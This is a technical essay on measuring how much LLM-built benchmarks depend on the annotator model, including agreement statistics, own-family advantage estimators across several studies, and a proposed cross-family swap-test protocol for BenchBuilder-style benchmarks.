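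Language models trained on the two selections had nearly the same average score over ten tests, 58.1 with Mixtral's labels and 58.0 with Nemotron's, but their scores on some individual tests differed a lot. On a test of common-sense questions, the Nemotron model scored 54.0 and the Mixtral model 46.9. On a test of social reasoning, the Nemotron model scored 34.3 and the Mixtral model 46.2. Without repeated training runs, we can't tell how much of these differences the annotators caused.

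### Measuring how far two annotators agree

Agreement on each of the seven criteria shows where two annotators differ. Cohen's kappa corrects the raw figure for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each annotator gave the same proportion of yeses but distributed them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

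For instance, suppose two annotators agree on 90% of prompts for both specificity and real-world application, and both say yes as often as GPT-3.5-Turbo did. They would agree by chance on 51% of specificity labels and 79% of real-world labels, so kappa would be 0.80 for specificity but only 0.53 for real-world application. If we apply GPT-3.5-Turbo's yes rate for each of the seven criteria, chance agreement averages about 58%, so GPT-4-Turbo's 85.6% agreement with the three-model majority corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.66.

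Kappa also depends on how strict each annotator is. If A says yes to half the prompts and B to 30%, they can agree on at most 80% of them, and kappa cannot exceed 0.6 even if A said yes to every prompt that B did. It therefore makes sense to report each annotator's yes rate for each criterion alongside kappa.

A Spearman correlation between the two annotators' quality scores measures how similarly they rank the whole pool of prompts, and it isn't affected if one annotator is stricter by a constant amount. Quality scores have only eight possible values, so many prompts will tie, and each should get the average of the tied ranks. The correlation can be high just because both annotators put greetings at the bottom. Recalculating it with the mean score for each topic shows whether the annotators favour the same topics, provided both use the same clusters.

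The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two annotators' selections as the number of prompts both select divided by the number that at least one selects. If the annotators select *a* and *b* prompts from a pool of *N*, they would share about *ab*/*N* prompts by chance. The same calculation works for the topics that remain after selection.

All these figures need to be compared with a rerun of the same annotator. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so an annotator may label a prompt differently the second time. Small changes matter here because nearly all passing prompts have only the minimum score. If each label had an independent 3% chance of changing between runs, about 16% of the prompts that scored 6 would fall below the cut-off. Two annotators are unlikely to agree more often than one annotator agrees with itself, so the rerun provides a noise floor. Disagreement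 up to that level need not be due to the change of model.

Ali and colleagues had each model score every document three times, but they do not report how well the repeated scores agreed. Cost is not much of an obstacle for BenchBuilder. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* estimates that labelling all 200,000 prompts costs about $500 with GPT-4-Turbo and $45 with Llama-3-70B.

### A worked example

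Suppose annotators A and B label a pool of 10,000 prompts with a cut-off of 6. A passes 1,800 prompts, B passes 900, and 600 of these pass with both. Together they select 2,100 different prompts, so the Jaccard index is 600/2,100, or 29%. If they selected prompts independently, they would share about 162, for an index of 6%.

The 29% is hard to interpret because the lists have different lengths. Even if A had passed all 900 of B's prompts, the index would have been only 50%. But a difference in strictness can't explain all of the disagreement, because A passed twice as many prompts as B and still rejected 300 of B's choices. The two annotators must also rank prompts differently.

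To equalise the pass rates, take only A's 900 best prompts. The number they share with B's list could be anything from 0 to 600, depending on where the shared prompts rank among A's 1,800. Suppose it is 450:

| | Fixed cut-off | Equal pass rates |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts A selects | 1,800 | 900 |
| Prompts B selects | 900 | 900 |
| Shared prompts | 600 | 450 |
| Shared prompts expected by chance | 162 | 81 |
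| Jaccard index | 29% | 33% |
| Jaccard index expected by chance | 6% | 5% |
| Highest possible Jaccard index | 50% | 100% |
| Kappa for pass or fail | 0.37 | 0.45 |

Equalizing the pass rates raises the Jaccard index only from 29% to 33%, so A's leniency is not the main reason the selections differ. Each annotator still rejects half of the other's choices. If a second run of A, again limited to its 900 best prompts, shared 720 with the first, the index for the two runs would be 67%. The 33% for A and B is closer to the 5% expected by chance than to that figure. The annotators do select different prompts, though their benchmarks might still rank models the same way.

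A percentile cut-off is hard to apply to BenchBuilder's scores because they are whole numbers, so many prompts can tie. If nearly all of A's 1,800 prompts in the example score exactly 6, the scores don't show which 900 are best. Choosing 900 at random would keep only about 300 of the 600 shared prompts and lower the index to 20%, making the annotators look more different than they are. JQL mostly avoids this problem because its filters produce continuous scores. A BenchBuilder user could get finer scores by averaging several runs of each annotator, or could compare the annotators at the whole-number cut-offs that bring their pass rates closest.

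Topics are easier to handle because their mean scores are already fine-grained. For their WildChat benchmark, the researchers found 185 high-quality topics and used the 125 with the highest scores. A swap test could likewise keep the same number of top-scoring topics for each annotator. But any percentile rule keeps the same share of a poor pool as of a good one, so a top-10% rule would still select prompts from a pool that contained only greetings.

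### Why the final prompt lists are the wrong comparison

BenchBuilder draws the final prompts at random, so the easiest check, counting the prompts two finished benchmarks have in common, would mostly measure chance.

The 185 WildChat topics contained just over 4,500 eligible prompts, or about 24 each, and the benchmark used two from each chosen topic. Repeating the draw with the same labels and topics would give each new prompt a 2-in-24 chance of being one of the original two, so the two benchmarks would share only about 8% of their prompts, or 21 out of 250.

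For Arena-Hard-Auto the overlap would be proportionally smaller still, because BenchBuilder also picked its 250 topics at random from more than 500. Two builds would have about half their topics in common. If the topics were about the same size as WildChat's, the builds would again share about 21 prompts, but out of 500, or roughly 4%. Even if the GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-3-70B benchmarks shared only 20 prompts, that would be about as many as identical labels would produce, so it wouldn't show that the annotators seriously disagreed.

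Real disagreement would be hard to detect by counting shared prompts. If the annotators agreed on only half the eligible prompts in each topic, the expected number of shared prompts would fall from about 21 to about 10, and chance alone can change such counts by several prompts. Fixing the random seed doesn't solve the problem, since one extra eligible prompt in a topic can change which two the program draws.

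The comparison should instead use every prompt and topic that passes the cut-offs, before any random draw. Equalising pass rates or calculating kappa also requires the labels of the prompts that failed, so anyone planning a swap test should save every label from both annotators.

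## Whether a benchmark favours the annotator's own model family

When two annotators select different prompts, the resulting benchmarks may favour different models. This is most worrying if a benchmark favours models from the annotator's own family, meaning models that share its developer or base model. A company's models could then rank higher because one of them helped build the benchmark. A model's own-family advantage is how much higher it scores when its own family built or labelled the benchmark than when another family did.

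BenchBuilder's annotator only selects prompts that people wrote. Most measurements of own-family advantage come from projects in which a model drafts the reference answers or writes the whole test. Those measurements don't apply directly to selection, because a model that writes a test has more ways to favour its own family.

### Separating the advantage from ability

If a family's models beat other models on the benchmark that the family built, the benchmark may favour them, or they may simply be better models.

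*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading this comparison can be. It studies judges rather than annotators, but the statistical problem is the same. Models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) answered 194 prompts. A judge from each family then compared the answers from every pair of families in both orders, dividing one point between the two answers each time.

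The Qwen and Yi judges were equally biased towards their own families. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620 points on average, while the other three judges gave them 0.544. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 0.497, while the other three gave them 0.421. The difference is 0.076 in both cases. Comparing each judge's scores for its own family with its scores for the other families makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased (0.620 against 0.460) and the Yi judge look fair (0.497 against 0.501), because that comparison ignores that the other judges also rated Qwen's answers highly and Yi's poorly.

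Across the four families, the naive comparison correlated at 0.95 with the models' ability. In the corrected comparison, every family got a lift from its own judge, from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, and these lifts no longer tracked ability.

The algebra explains why. Let *P*(*j*, *c*) be the average support that judge *j* gives candidate family *c*:

*P*(*j*, *c*) = μ + *a*ⱼ + *b*𝒸 + γⱼ𝒸.

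Here μ is the overall average, *a* is the judge's general generosity, *b* is the candidate's strength, and γ is whatever is particular to that judge and candidate. The *b* terms sum to zero, and so do the γ terms for each judge and for each candidate. For a family *f*, the two comparisons then give:

- its own answers against the other three families', under its own judge: 4/3 × (*b*_f + γ_ff)
- its own judge against the other three judges, on its own answers: 4/3 × γ_ff

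Only the comparison between judges removes the family's strength, *b*_f. It does so by holding the tested model fixed and changing the judge.

Benchmarks need one more correction. Every judge in this experiment had the same number of points to give out, so general generosity cancelled out. An annotator has no such limit, and if it selects easier prompts, every model's score may rise. The remedy is to subtract the change in the scores of unrelated models:

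advantage = [*S*(own, *m*) − *S*(other, *m*)] − [*S*(own, *u*) − *S*(other, *u*)].

*S*(own, *m*) is model *m*'s score on the benchmark its own family built, *S*(other, *m*) is its score on another family's benchmark, and *u* is the average of models from neither family. Taking the difference *S*(own, *m*) − *S*(other, *m*) removes the effect of the model's ability. Subtracting the same difference for *u* removes the effect of any difference in difficulty between the benchmarks. The result is only as reliable as the choice of unrelated models, and it can mislead if scores on either benchmark are close to the maximum.

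Researchers can also use human ratings to account for ability. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had people and nine language models score 5,364 answers. They regressed each judge's scores on the human scores, with extra terms for answers from the judge itself and from other models in its family. GPT and Claude judges scored other models in their families higher than the human ratings would predict, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. If both benchmarks in a swap test have the same judge, most of this favouritism should cancel out.

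### When the model only selects prompts

The BenchBuilder experiment used annotators from two model families and tested the same models on both benchmarks, which is nearly the right design for this estimator. But the estimator requires each model's score on both benchmarks, and Li and colleagues published only summary measures.

On each benchmark, the squared differences between the models' ranks and their human ranks added up to 6. A three-place difference would have contributed 9 on its own, so no model was more than two places from its human rank. If GPT-4-Turbo's selection helped OpenAI's models, it lifted none of them more than two places above where voters put them. An advantage that small could still have put the wrong model first.

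On Arena-Hard-Auto, the estimator would use win rates against GPT-4-0314, which is also an OpenAI model. If the selected prompts suited OpenAI's models in general, the baseline's answers would improve too. OpenAI's other models might then score no higher than before, while other developers' models scored lower. OpenAI's scores alone would not show this advantage, but subtracting the change in unrelated models' scores would.

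Some studies test selection more directly, though they select prompts by model responses rather than quality labels. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) examines adversarial filtering, which uses a model to remove items that are easy for it. Filtering with a stronger model lowered every tested model's score. It also greatly distorted the models' relative performance on two datasets that test whether one sentence follows from another. When a tested model shared its pretrained base with the filtering model, its rank either fell or stayed the same. Selection thus put the filtering model's own family at a disadvantage, probably because many of the same items are easy for related models.

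*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports a similar effect in legal multiple-choice questions. The filter ran until Claude Haiku 4.5, shown only the answer options, got just 20.4% of the remaining items right. GPT-5.6, also shown only the options, got 51.5% of the same items right. The filter seems to have removed clues that Haiku could use and left many that GPT-5.6 could. Models whose guesses without the question resembled Haiku's also appeared to lose more from the filtering, but this pattern is based on twelve data points and depends heavily on one of them.

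Selecting questions could also favour the model families used to select them. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, keeps only harmful questions that models from at least two of five families refused to answer. Its builders checked whether those five families scored higher than three models from other families. Two did, and the paper attributes this to their generally stronger safety. That may be right, but the check compares different models on one benchmark, so it cannot show whether a family scored well because it is safer or because the filter favoured it. A weaker family could also have gained from the filter and still scored below the three outside models.

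Whether a benchmark helps or hurts a model's family depends on how that model is used to select questions. Keeping questions the model gets wrong tends to hurt other models in its family, while keeping questions it answers well could help them. BenchBuilder's annotator never answers the prompts, so neither effect applies directly.

The bias that Awuni and colleagues measured in judges may not carry over to annotators. Judges could predict answers from their own family better, with each token about twice as probable on average as in other families' answers. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated same-family effect by 61%. BenchBuilder's annotator reads prompts that people wrote, so it cannot favour text from its own family. The most likely remaining source of bias is that an annotator may give higher quality scores to prompts on topics its family is good at. None of these studies shows whether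 that happens.

### When the model drafts the reference answers

*CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz et al., 2026) provides the clearest measurement of own-family advantage. Its benchmark tests whether models can read a paper about a dataset and fill in 30 standard fields, such as the dataset's licence, creators and known biases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the reference answers for 102 papers, and at least three people then checked each entry against the paper. They rated 83.4% of the drafted entries fully correct, so most of the reference answers are in Sonnet's own words.

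The researchers repeated the process for ten papers, starting from drafts by GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.673 to 0.930, and Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.824 to 0.634. But the other models ranked similarly under both sets of references, with a Spearman correlation of 0.903.

That correlation covers the ten other models that filled in all the fields in a single pass. Including the two drafting models lowers it only to 0.85, even though GPT-5.4 moves from fourth place to first and Sonnet 4.5 drops from first to fifth. Rank correlation can therefore be high even when a benchmark gives one model a large advantage.

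The published scores are detailed enough to apply the estimator. Seven of the single-pass models come from neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. They average 0.5264 with Sonnet's drafts and 0.5217 with GPT-5.4's, so the two sets of references are about equally hard. GPT-5.4's advantage is

(0.930 − 0.673) − (0.5217 − 0.5264) = 0.262.

The same calculation works for the other models from the two families:

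| Tested model | Score with own family's drafts | Score with other family's drafts | Lead over unrelated models with own family's drafts | Own-family advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.930 | 0.673 | 0.408 | 0.262 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.678 | 0.608 | 0.156 | 0.075 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.824 | 0.634 | 0.298 | 0.185 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.708 | 0.645 | 0.182 | 0.058 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.695 | 0.681 | 0.169 | 0.009 |

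Sonnet 4.6 leads by 0.169 on its own family's benchmark. Almost all of that lead reflects its ability, because it does nearly as well when the drafts come from GPT-5.4.

The drafting models gained far more than their relatives. The seven unrelated models' scores changed by between −0.038 and +0.027 from one set to the other, which roughly indicates the noise. The advantages of GPT-5.4 Mini and Opus 4.7 are larger than any of these changes, while Sonnet 4.6's is well within that range.

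Arda and colleagues leave Sonnet 4.5 out of their main ranking because it drafted the references, but comparisons between other Claude models and their rivals can still be biased. Opus 4.7 beats GPT-5.4 Mini by 0.100 when Sonnet drafts the references and loses to it by 0.033 when GPT-5.4 does. With only ten papers, chance may explain part of that reversal. Two sets of drafts are also too few to tell how much a model gains from its own family's drafts and how much it loses from the rival family's. Drafts from a third family would help.

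#### Repeating the draft

The drafting models probably gained so much because they were repeating their own work. The single-pass test uses the same prompt that produced Sonnet's drafts, with the randomness setting at zero. A model that drafted the references will therefore repeat many of its earlier answers, most of which people have already accepted.

Results from multi-step systems support this explanation. Arda and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 in systems that divide the task among several calls to the model. Three of these designs also have results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which can serve as the unrelated model:

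| System | Change for GPT-5.4 | Change for Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel Specialists | +0.073 | −0.022 | 0.095 |
| Triage + Critique | +0.039 | +0.014 | 0.025 |
| ReAct | −0.059 | −0.079 | 0.020 |

Changes are measured from Sonnet's drafts to GPT-5.4's. The model that gained 0.262 in a single pass gained less than 0.1 when it worked through the task differently. In the ReAct row, GPT-5.4's score fell on its own family's references, but Gemini's fell further. The estimator needs unrelated models because GPT-5.4's drop, taken alone, would look like a disadvantage.

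When a question has several reasonable answers, people who check a draft may also accept the one it gives. The reviewers disagreed, for example, about whether a dataset's publisher is the website that hosts it, the venue of the paper or the authors' institution. If they accept the draft's choice, that choice becomes the reference, and a model that gives another defensible answer loses points. Arena-Hard-Auto has no reference answers, so its annotator cannot gain an advantage this way.

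The researchers also ranked the systems on only the 376 of 3,060 entries where people had replaced the draft with their own answer. That ranking had a correlation of 0.882 with the full ranking. When two other models paraphrased the free-text references for 30 papers, the correlation was 0.98. Both results support the overall order, but rank correlations are a poor measure of the size of any one model's advantage.

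### When the model writes the test

In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests of mathematics and language understanding, including the answers. They divided each model's accuracy on its own test by the average accuracy of a group of reference models, to adjust for difficulty, then subtracted the same ratio for a human-made benchmark. The average difference, which they call self-bias, was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models averaged 60% correct, a self-bias of 0.103 would equal about six percentage points of accuracy.

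This method also holds the tested model fixed, but it uses a human benchmark instead of another family's. Yuan and colleagues found signs that some models had been trained on the human benchmarks. This would inflate those models' scores on them and make their self-bias look too small.

They also measured three possible sources of the bias separately:

| What the tested model supplied | Mathematics | Language understanding |
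|---|---|---|
| Answers to human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Questions, reworded and answered by another model | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wording of human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The answers the annotator model records matter most. If it records a wrong answer as correct and makes the same mistake when tested, it gets credit for the mistake, while a model that answers correctly is marked wrong.

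BenchBuilder's annotator chooses from a pool of human prompts and supplies neither wording nor answers. The closest comparison in the table is the choice of questions, which contributed much less than the answers on both tasks. That is mildly reassuring, but choosing existing prompts differs from inventing questions, so these figures don't give an estimate for BenchBuilder.

#### Three models that rank themselves first

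Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, tested translation into English from four languages with little training data: Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language. All three models translated every text, and the model that wrote the texts also judged the translations. The table gives each model's average rank, where lower is better and ties are possible:

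| Tested model | Gemini's benchmark | GPT's benchmark | Claude's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

Each model came first on the benchmark it built. A developer who used only one of these benchmarks would have concluded that the model that built it was the best translator.

Because each model was both writer and judge, Xu and colleagues repeated the test with an independent translation metric as the judge. The average improvement in a model's rank on its own texts fell from 0.26 to 0.12 places for Gemini, from 0.29 to 0.24 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.55 to 0.09 for Claude. Writing the test seems to account for most of GPT-4.1's advantage but only a small part of Claude's.

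The researchers trace much of the writing effect to repetitive text. In Aymara and Bemba, 22.3% of Gemini's texts repeated short phrases many times, and models tended to translate their own repetitive texts better than other models did. Selecting prompts that people wrote avoids this problem.

In a further experiment, which is closer to Arena-Hard-Auto, the models wrote chatbot prompts and judged the answers. Xu and colleagues describe the bias as near zero for English and Korean prompts and much larger for Bemba and Aymara. In English, however, GPT-4.1 ranked 0.205 places better on its own benchmark than on the other two, which is not obviously near zero.

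GPT-4.1's English benchmark gave all three models better ranks than the other benchmarks did, probably because it produced more ties. When each benchmark's average effect on the three models is subtracted, the own-benchmark advantage in English is 0.06 places for Gemini, 0.06 for GPT-4.1 and 0.10 for Claude. In Bemba, it is 0.39 for Gemini, 0.09 for GPT-4.1 and 0.31 for Claude. The English advantages are small but all positive, and they include the effect of judging as well as writing.

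#### A pipeline that checks its work by running code

von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOBAXBUILDER*, found no such advantage. Their pipeline writes programming tasks for the server side of web applications, along with tests of whether a program works and attacks that check whether it is secure. GPT-5 led the construction of 40 tasks, using trial solutions from itself, Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 Coder. The researchers then built another 40 tasks with Gemini 3 Pro in charge and trial solutions from Gemini, Llama 3.3 70B, Codestral and Grok 4.

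The two benchmarks ranked the tested models similarly, with correlations of 0.93 for working programs and 0.91 for programs that were also secure. As CroissantMiner shows, correlations this high don't rule out a large advantage for one model. The researchers therefore estimated the expected relationship between scores on the two benchmarks from six models that had built neither. The models that had built the benchmarks did not depart systematically from that relationship.

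Running code plausibly explains the difference from *SILENCER*, where the largest source of bias was a model's own wrong answers. AutoBaxBuilder discards a task unless at least one trial solution passes all the functional tests. It keeps an attack only if it succeeds against a vulnerable program and fails against a secure version. A mistaken test is therefore less likely to survive, unless the trial solutions share the mistake. Scoring also works by running programs, so no judge can favour its own family's style.

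These checks still depend partly on a model. When a test and a solution disagree, the lead model decides which is wrong, and it could misread the task the same way each time. Comparisons with human work suggest this isn't common. On 28 existing tasks, the pipeline's functional tests agreed with expert-written tests on 80.9% of solutions, and some disagreements came from errors in the experts' tests. The researchers also inspected 71 attacks by hand and found only one unsound.

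The evidence against an own-family advantage is weaker than the evidence against an advantage for the builder models themselves, because all six comparison models come from the same families as the builders. Two Claude models, two Qwen models and GPT-4o are from families that helped to build the first benchmark, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is from the family that led the construction of the second. If the first benchmark favoured whole families, most of the comparison models would have gained along with the builders, and the advantage would have been hard to see.

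The same scores would allow a better test, because no model family helped build both benchmarks. Von Arx and colleagues could measure how each model's score changes from one benchmark to the other, then compare the average change for all OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Qwen models with the average for all Google, Meta, Mistral and xAI models. If each group did relatively better on the benchmark its own families built, that would be evidence of an own-family advantage.

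## Designing a swap test across model families

BenchBuilder's swap test used one new annotator, one random draw per annotator and apparently one judge, so its result has several possible explanations. A fuller test needs more annotators, repeated draws, several judges, and control benchmarks built without the original annotation. It would cost roughly $35,000 at late-2026 prices, mostly for judging answers.

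### The protocol

1. Remove duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts from the pool, then save the list.
2. Compute the embeddings and topic clusters once, and save each prompt's topic. UMAP uses random numbers, so a second clustering could move prompts between topics even if the annotator stayed the same.
3. Have each annotator label every prompt in the pool, using the same instruction. Leave out the first pass by GPT-3.5-Turbo, which would hide some prompts from the new annotators.
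4. Apply the same cut-offs to every annotator's scores, and repeat the selection with equal pass rates to remove differences in strictness.
5. Draw five benchmarks from each annotator's surviving prompts. Each draw takes two prompts from each of 250 topics, as BenchBuilder does.
6. Have every tested model answer every prompt, and have every judge compare every answer with the same baseline model's answer.

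BenchBuilder also screens the final prompts for personal information and offensive content. In a swap test, it is safer to screen the whole pool before any annotator sees it. Otherwise the screening could remove more prompts from one annotator's benchmark than from another's.

If the prompts are drawn independently for each annotator, two annotators with identical labels would still get mostly different prompts. One remedy is to give every topic and every prompt a random number before the draw. Each benchmark then takes the 250 surviving topics with the lowest numbers, and the two lowest-numbered eligible prompts in each. If a topic has 24 eligible prompts under annotator A and annotator B rejects one of them, independent draws would probably share no prompt from that topic. When both annotators use the same numbers, their prompts for that topic differ only if the rejected prompt has one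 of the two lowest numbers, a 1-in-12 chance. Each of the five draws needs a new set of numbers, shared by all the annotators.

Five draws per annotator show how much a benchmark's results vary when the labels stay the same. Each annotator should also label the pool a second time, since its labels may change between runs.

### Why every judge should score every benchmark

If one model is both annotator and judge, its preferences affect both which prompts are selected and how answers are scored. A model with a preference for programming could select more programming prompts and then penalise coding errors heavily. Replacing the model in both roles at once would change the results, but nobody could tell which role caused the change.

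Crossing the two roles solves this. Suppose OpenAI's tested models lead unrelated models by these invented margins, in points:

| | OpenAI judge | Google judge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI annotator | 9 | 4 |
| Google annotator | 6 | 3 |

The top-left and bottom-right cells alone show the lead falling from 9 points to 3, but not how much of the drop comes from changing the annotator and how much from changing the judge. All four cells show that the OpenAI annotator adds 3 points under the OpenAI judge and 1 point under the Google judge. The 2-point difference is an interaction, meaning that the annotator's effect depends on the judge. This could happen if the OpenAI annotator selected prompts that call for the kind of answer the OpenAI judge scores highly.

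BenchBuilder's published results fill only three of the four cells for GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-3-70B. The revised *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* reports these results for four judges and 20 tested models, all on prompts that GPT-4-Turbo selected:

| Judge | Confidence agreement | Separability | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 90.9% | 87.4% | 93.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.8% | 82.1% | 95.2% |
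| Claude 3 Opus | 66.7% | 83.7% | 77.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 65.6% | 81.6% | 70.5% |

In these revised figures, changing the judge from GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-3-70B lowers confidence agreement by 25.3 points, while changing the annotator lowers it by 2.4. Nobody has published the judge comparison for the ten models in the annotator test, so the ratio of the two effects is uncertain.

The two changes also produced different kinds of error. Llama-3-70B confidently reversed the human ranking of at least ten pairs of models when it was the judge, but it seems to have caused no confident reversals as the annotator. As the judge, it separated 155 of the 190 pairs, close to GPT-4-Turbo's 166. Human votes left about 27 pairs undecided, so voters had ordered at least 128 of those 155. The 65.6% agreement corresponds to a net score of about 107 (agreements minus reversals), which is possible only if Llama-3-70B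 confidently reversed at least ten pairs.

The fourth cell, with Llama-3-70B in both roles, is missing. A builder who wants to use only open models needs that result. If the two effects added up, agreement there would be about 63%, but an interaction could make it higher or lower.

The paper's check for self-bias has the same gap. It compares the benchmark's rankings of OpenAI and Anthropic models with rankings from human votes on hard prompts. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, five OpenAI models ranked 0.6 places too high on average, and four Claude models ranked 1.0 place too low. (The paper prints 0.8 for Claude because it divides the total by five instead of four.) When the researchers combined GPT-4-Turbo's judgments with Gemini 1.5 Pro's, the OpenAI models ranked 0.4 places too low and the Claude models 0.5 places too high. The change came from the judges, because the prompts were the same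 in both cases. GPT-4-Turbo had chosen those prompts, so the comparison doesn't measure how its selection affected either family.

### Two prompt sets and twelve judges

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a crossed experiment of this kind in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, but they varied the whole prompt set instead of the annotator. Twelve judges scored the same 18 models on the 500 Arena-Hard-Auto prompts and on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, an older benchmark. The researchers compared each ranking with human votes on Chatbot Arena.

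These are the Spearman correlations for five of the judges, when each judge simply chose the better of two answers:

| Judge | AlpacaEval prompts | Arena-Hard-Auto prompts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

All twelve judges did better with the Arena-Hard-Auto prompts, but the improvement was small for GPT-4-Turbo and large for Qwen. A researcher who used only one judge would therefore reach a conclusion about the prompt set that depended on which judge they chose. An annotator swap could have the same problem. BenchBuilder's swap test probably used only GPT-4-Turbo, the judge least affected by the choice of prompts in this comparison.

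The format of the judgment also affects the correlation. When Gao and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B score each answer separately and combined the scores with the Bradley–Terry method, the correlation fell from 0.88 on AlpacaEval to 0.72 on Arena-Hard-Auto. This is one of the exceptions in their results to their claim that Arena-Hard-Auto prompts always give higher correlations. A swap test should therefore keep the judging instruction, the method of combining verdicts, and the baseline model fixed.

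The experiment shows that the effect of a prompt set can depend heavily on the judge, which is the main reason to use a crossed design. It doesn't estimate annotator dependence, because switching from AlpacaEval to Arena-Hard-Auto is a bigger change than switching annotators. The two sets differ in size and take their prompts from different sources.

### Comparison arms

Comparing annotators shows whether they give similar results, but not why. Finding out why requires control benchmarks, or arms, that go through the same draws and judges.

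#### Random prompts

A benchmark of random prompts shows how much the filtering adds. BenchBuilder's random baselines came straight from the pool, so they lack both Arena-Hard-Auto's quality filter and its even spread over topics. A popular topic can fill much of a random sample, while BenchBuilder takes at most two prompts from it. Part of the reported gain may therefore come from the even spread. A better control draws two random prompts from each of 250 random topics, which leaves the quality filter as the only difference.

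#### A cheap rule

Another control replaces the annotator with a rule that needs no language model, such as keeping the longest prompts or those that contain code. Such a rule might work quite well, because a long prompt has more room for specific requirements and a programming task easily meets the criteria for domain knowledge and technical accuracy. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* acknowledges that the seven criteria may favour technical subjects.

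For a fair comparison, the rule should keep the same share of prompts and topics as the annotators. For example, a length rule could rank the prompts by length, keep the top 18%, and rank the topics by average prompt length. The researchers should choose the rule before they see any results, because if they try enough rules, one will probably do well by chance.

If the simple rule matches the annotators, their judgement didn't produce the gain. Similar results from two annotators would then be unsurprising, because both may just be selecting long or technical prompts.

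Even if a length rule achieved only part of the gain, it would change how the swap test should be interpreted. GPT-4-Turbo's selection gained about 31 points of confidence agreement over random prompts, and the two annotators differed by 2.4 points. If a length rule gained 25 points, the annotator's judgement would account for only about 6, and the 2.4-point difference would be a large share of that.

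#### A reworded instruction

The last control keeps the same annotator but rewords the seven questions. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) had language models label business texts and found that choices such as the instruction's wording or the model could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points. They recommend varying the wording and the model separately, and repeating runs, to measure how much each contributes. Scoring prompts is a different task, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

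BenchBuilder's instruction exists in two versions. The version in the paper tells the annotator to explain its answer on each criterion before listing the numbers, while the version in the published code asks only for the list. Explaining first can change a model's answer, so comparing the two versions would be a realistic test. The questions could also be reworded, for instance by replacing the phrase about complexity that makes little sense for a single prompt.

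If rewording the instruction changes the results as much as replacing the annotator does, the benchmark depends on both, and a builder who replaced only the annotator would miss the dependence on wording. If neither change affects the results more than a rerun does, the labels are stable enough for this purpose.

### What counts as another family

Two models can be related because they share a developer or a base model, or because one was trained on the other's outputs. These criteria can produce different groupings. Among BenchBuilder's 20 tested models, only Llama-2-70b-chat comes from Meta, but Tulu-2-DPO-70B (Allen Institute for AI) and Vicuna-33B (LMSYS) were also built on Meta's Llama models. Grouping by base model therefore gives the Llama family three members instead of one.

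Vicuna is also linked to OpenAI, because LMSYS trained it on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. Starling-LM-7B has a similar link, since its training used GPT-4's rankings of answers. If Vicuna did well on a benchmark that GPT-4-Turbo had annotated, it would be hard to say whether Vicuna should count as an unrelated model.

Annotators in a swap test should come from different developers and have different base models. It is harder to rule out that an annotator was trained on another model's outputs, because developers rarely publish all their training data. If an annotator is known to have been trained this way, it makes sense to analyse the results with and without it.

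A general claim about model families seems to require testing annotators from at least three of them. Two families give only one comparison. If their benchmarks disagree, we can't tell which is unusual, and if they agree, the two families may just happen to be alike. Three families give three comparisons, which can show when one annotator differs from the other two, though three is still a small sample.

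The test also needs to separate the effect of family from that of ability, for instance by including a strong and a weak annotator from the same family. If those two differ as much as annotators from different families do, ability could plausibly explain the differences between families.

#### Choosing the tested models

The tested models should include several from each annotator's family, because models in the same family may not benefit equally. In CroissantMiner, for example, one other Claude model gained noticeably from Claude Sonnet 4.5's drafts, while another hardly gained at all. With only one model from a family, the test could easily miss an advantage or make an atypical one look typical. BenchBuilder's list has only one Meta model, so it is poorly suited to measuring an advantage for Llama's family.

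Some of the tested models should come from outside the annotators' families, because the own-family estimator uses them to correct for differences in difficulty. The baseline model should also come from outside those families, unlike GPT-4-0314 in Arena-Hard-Auto.

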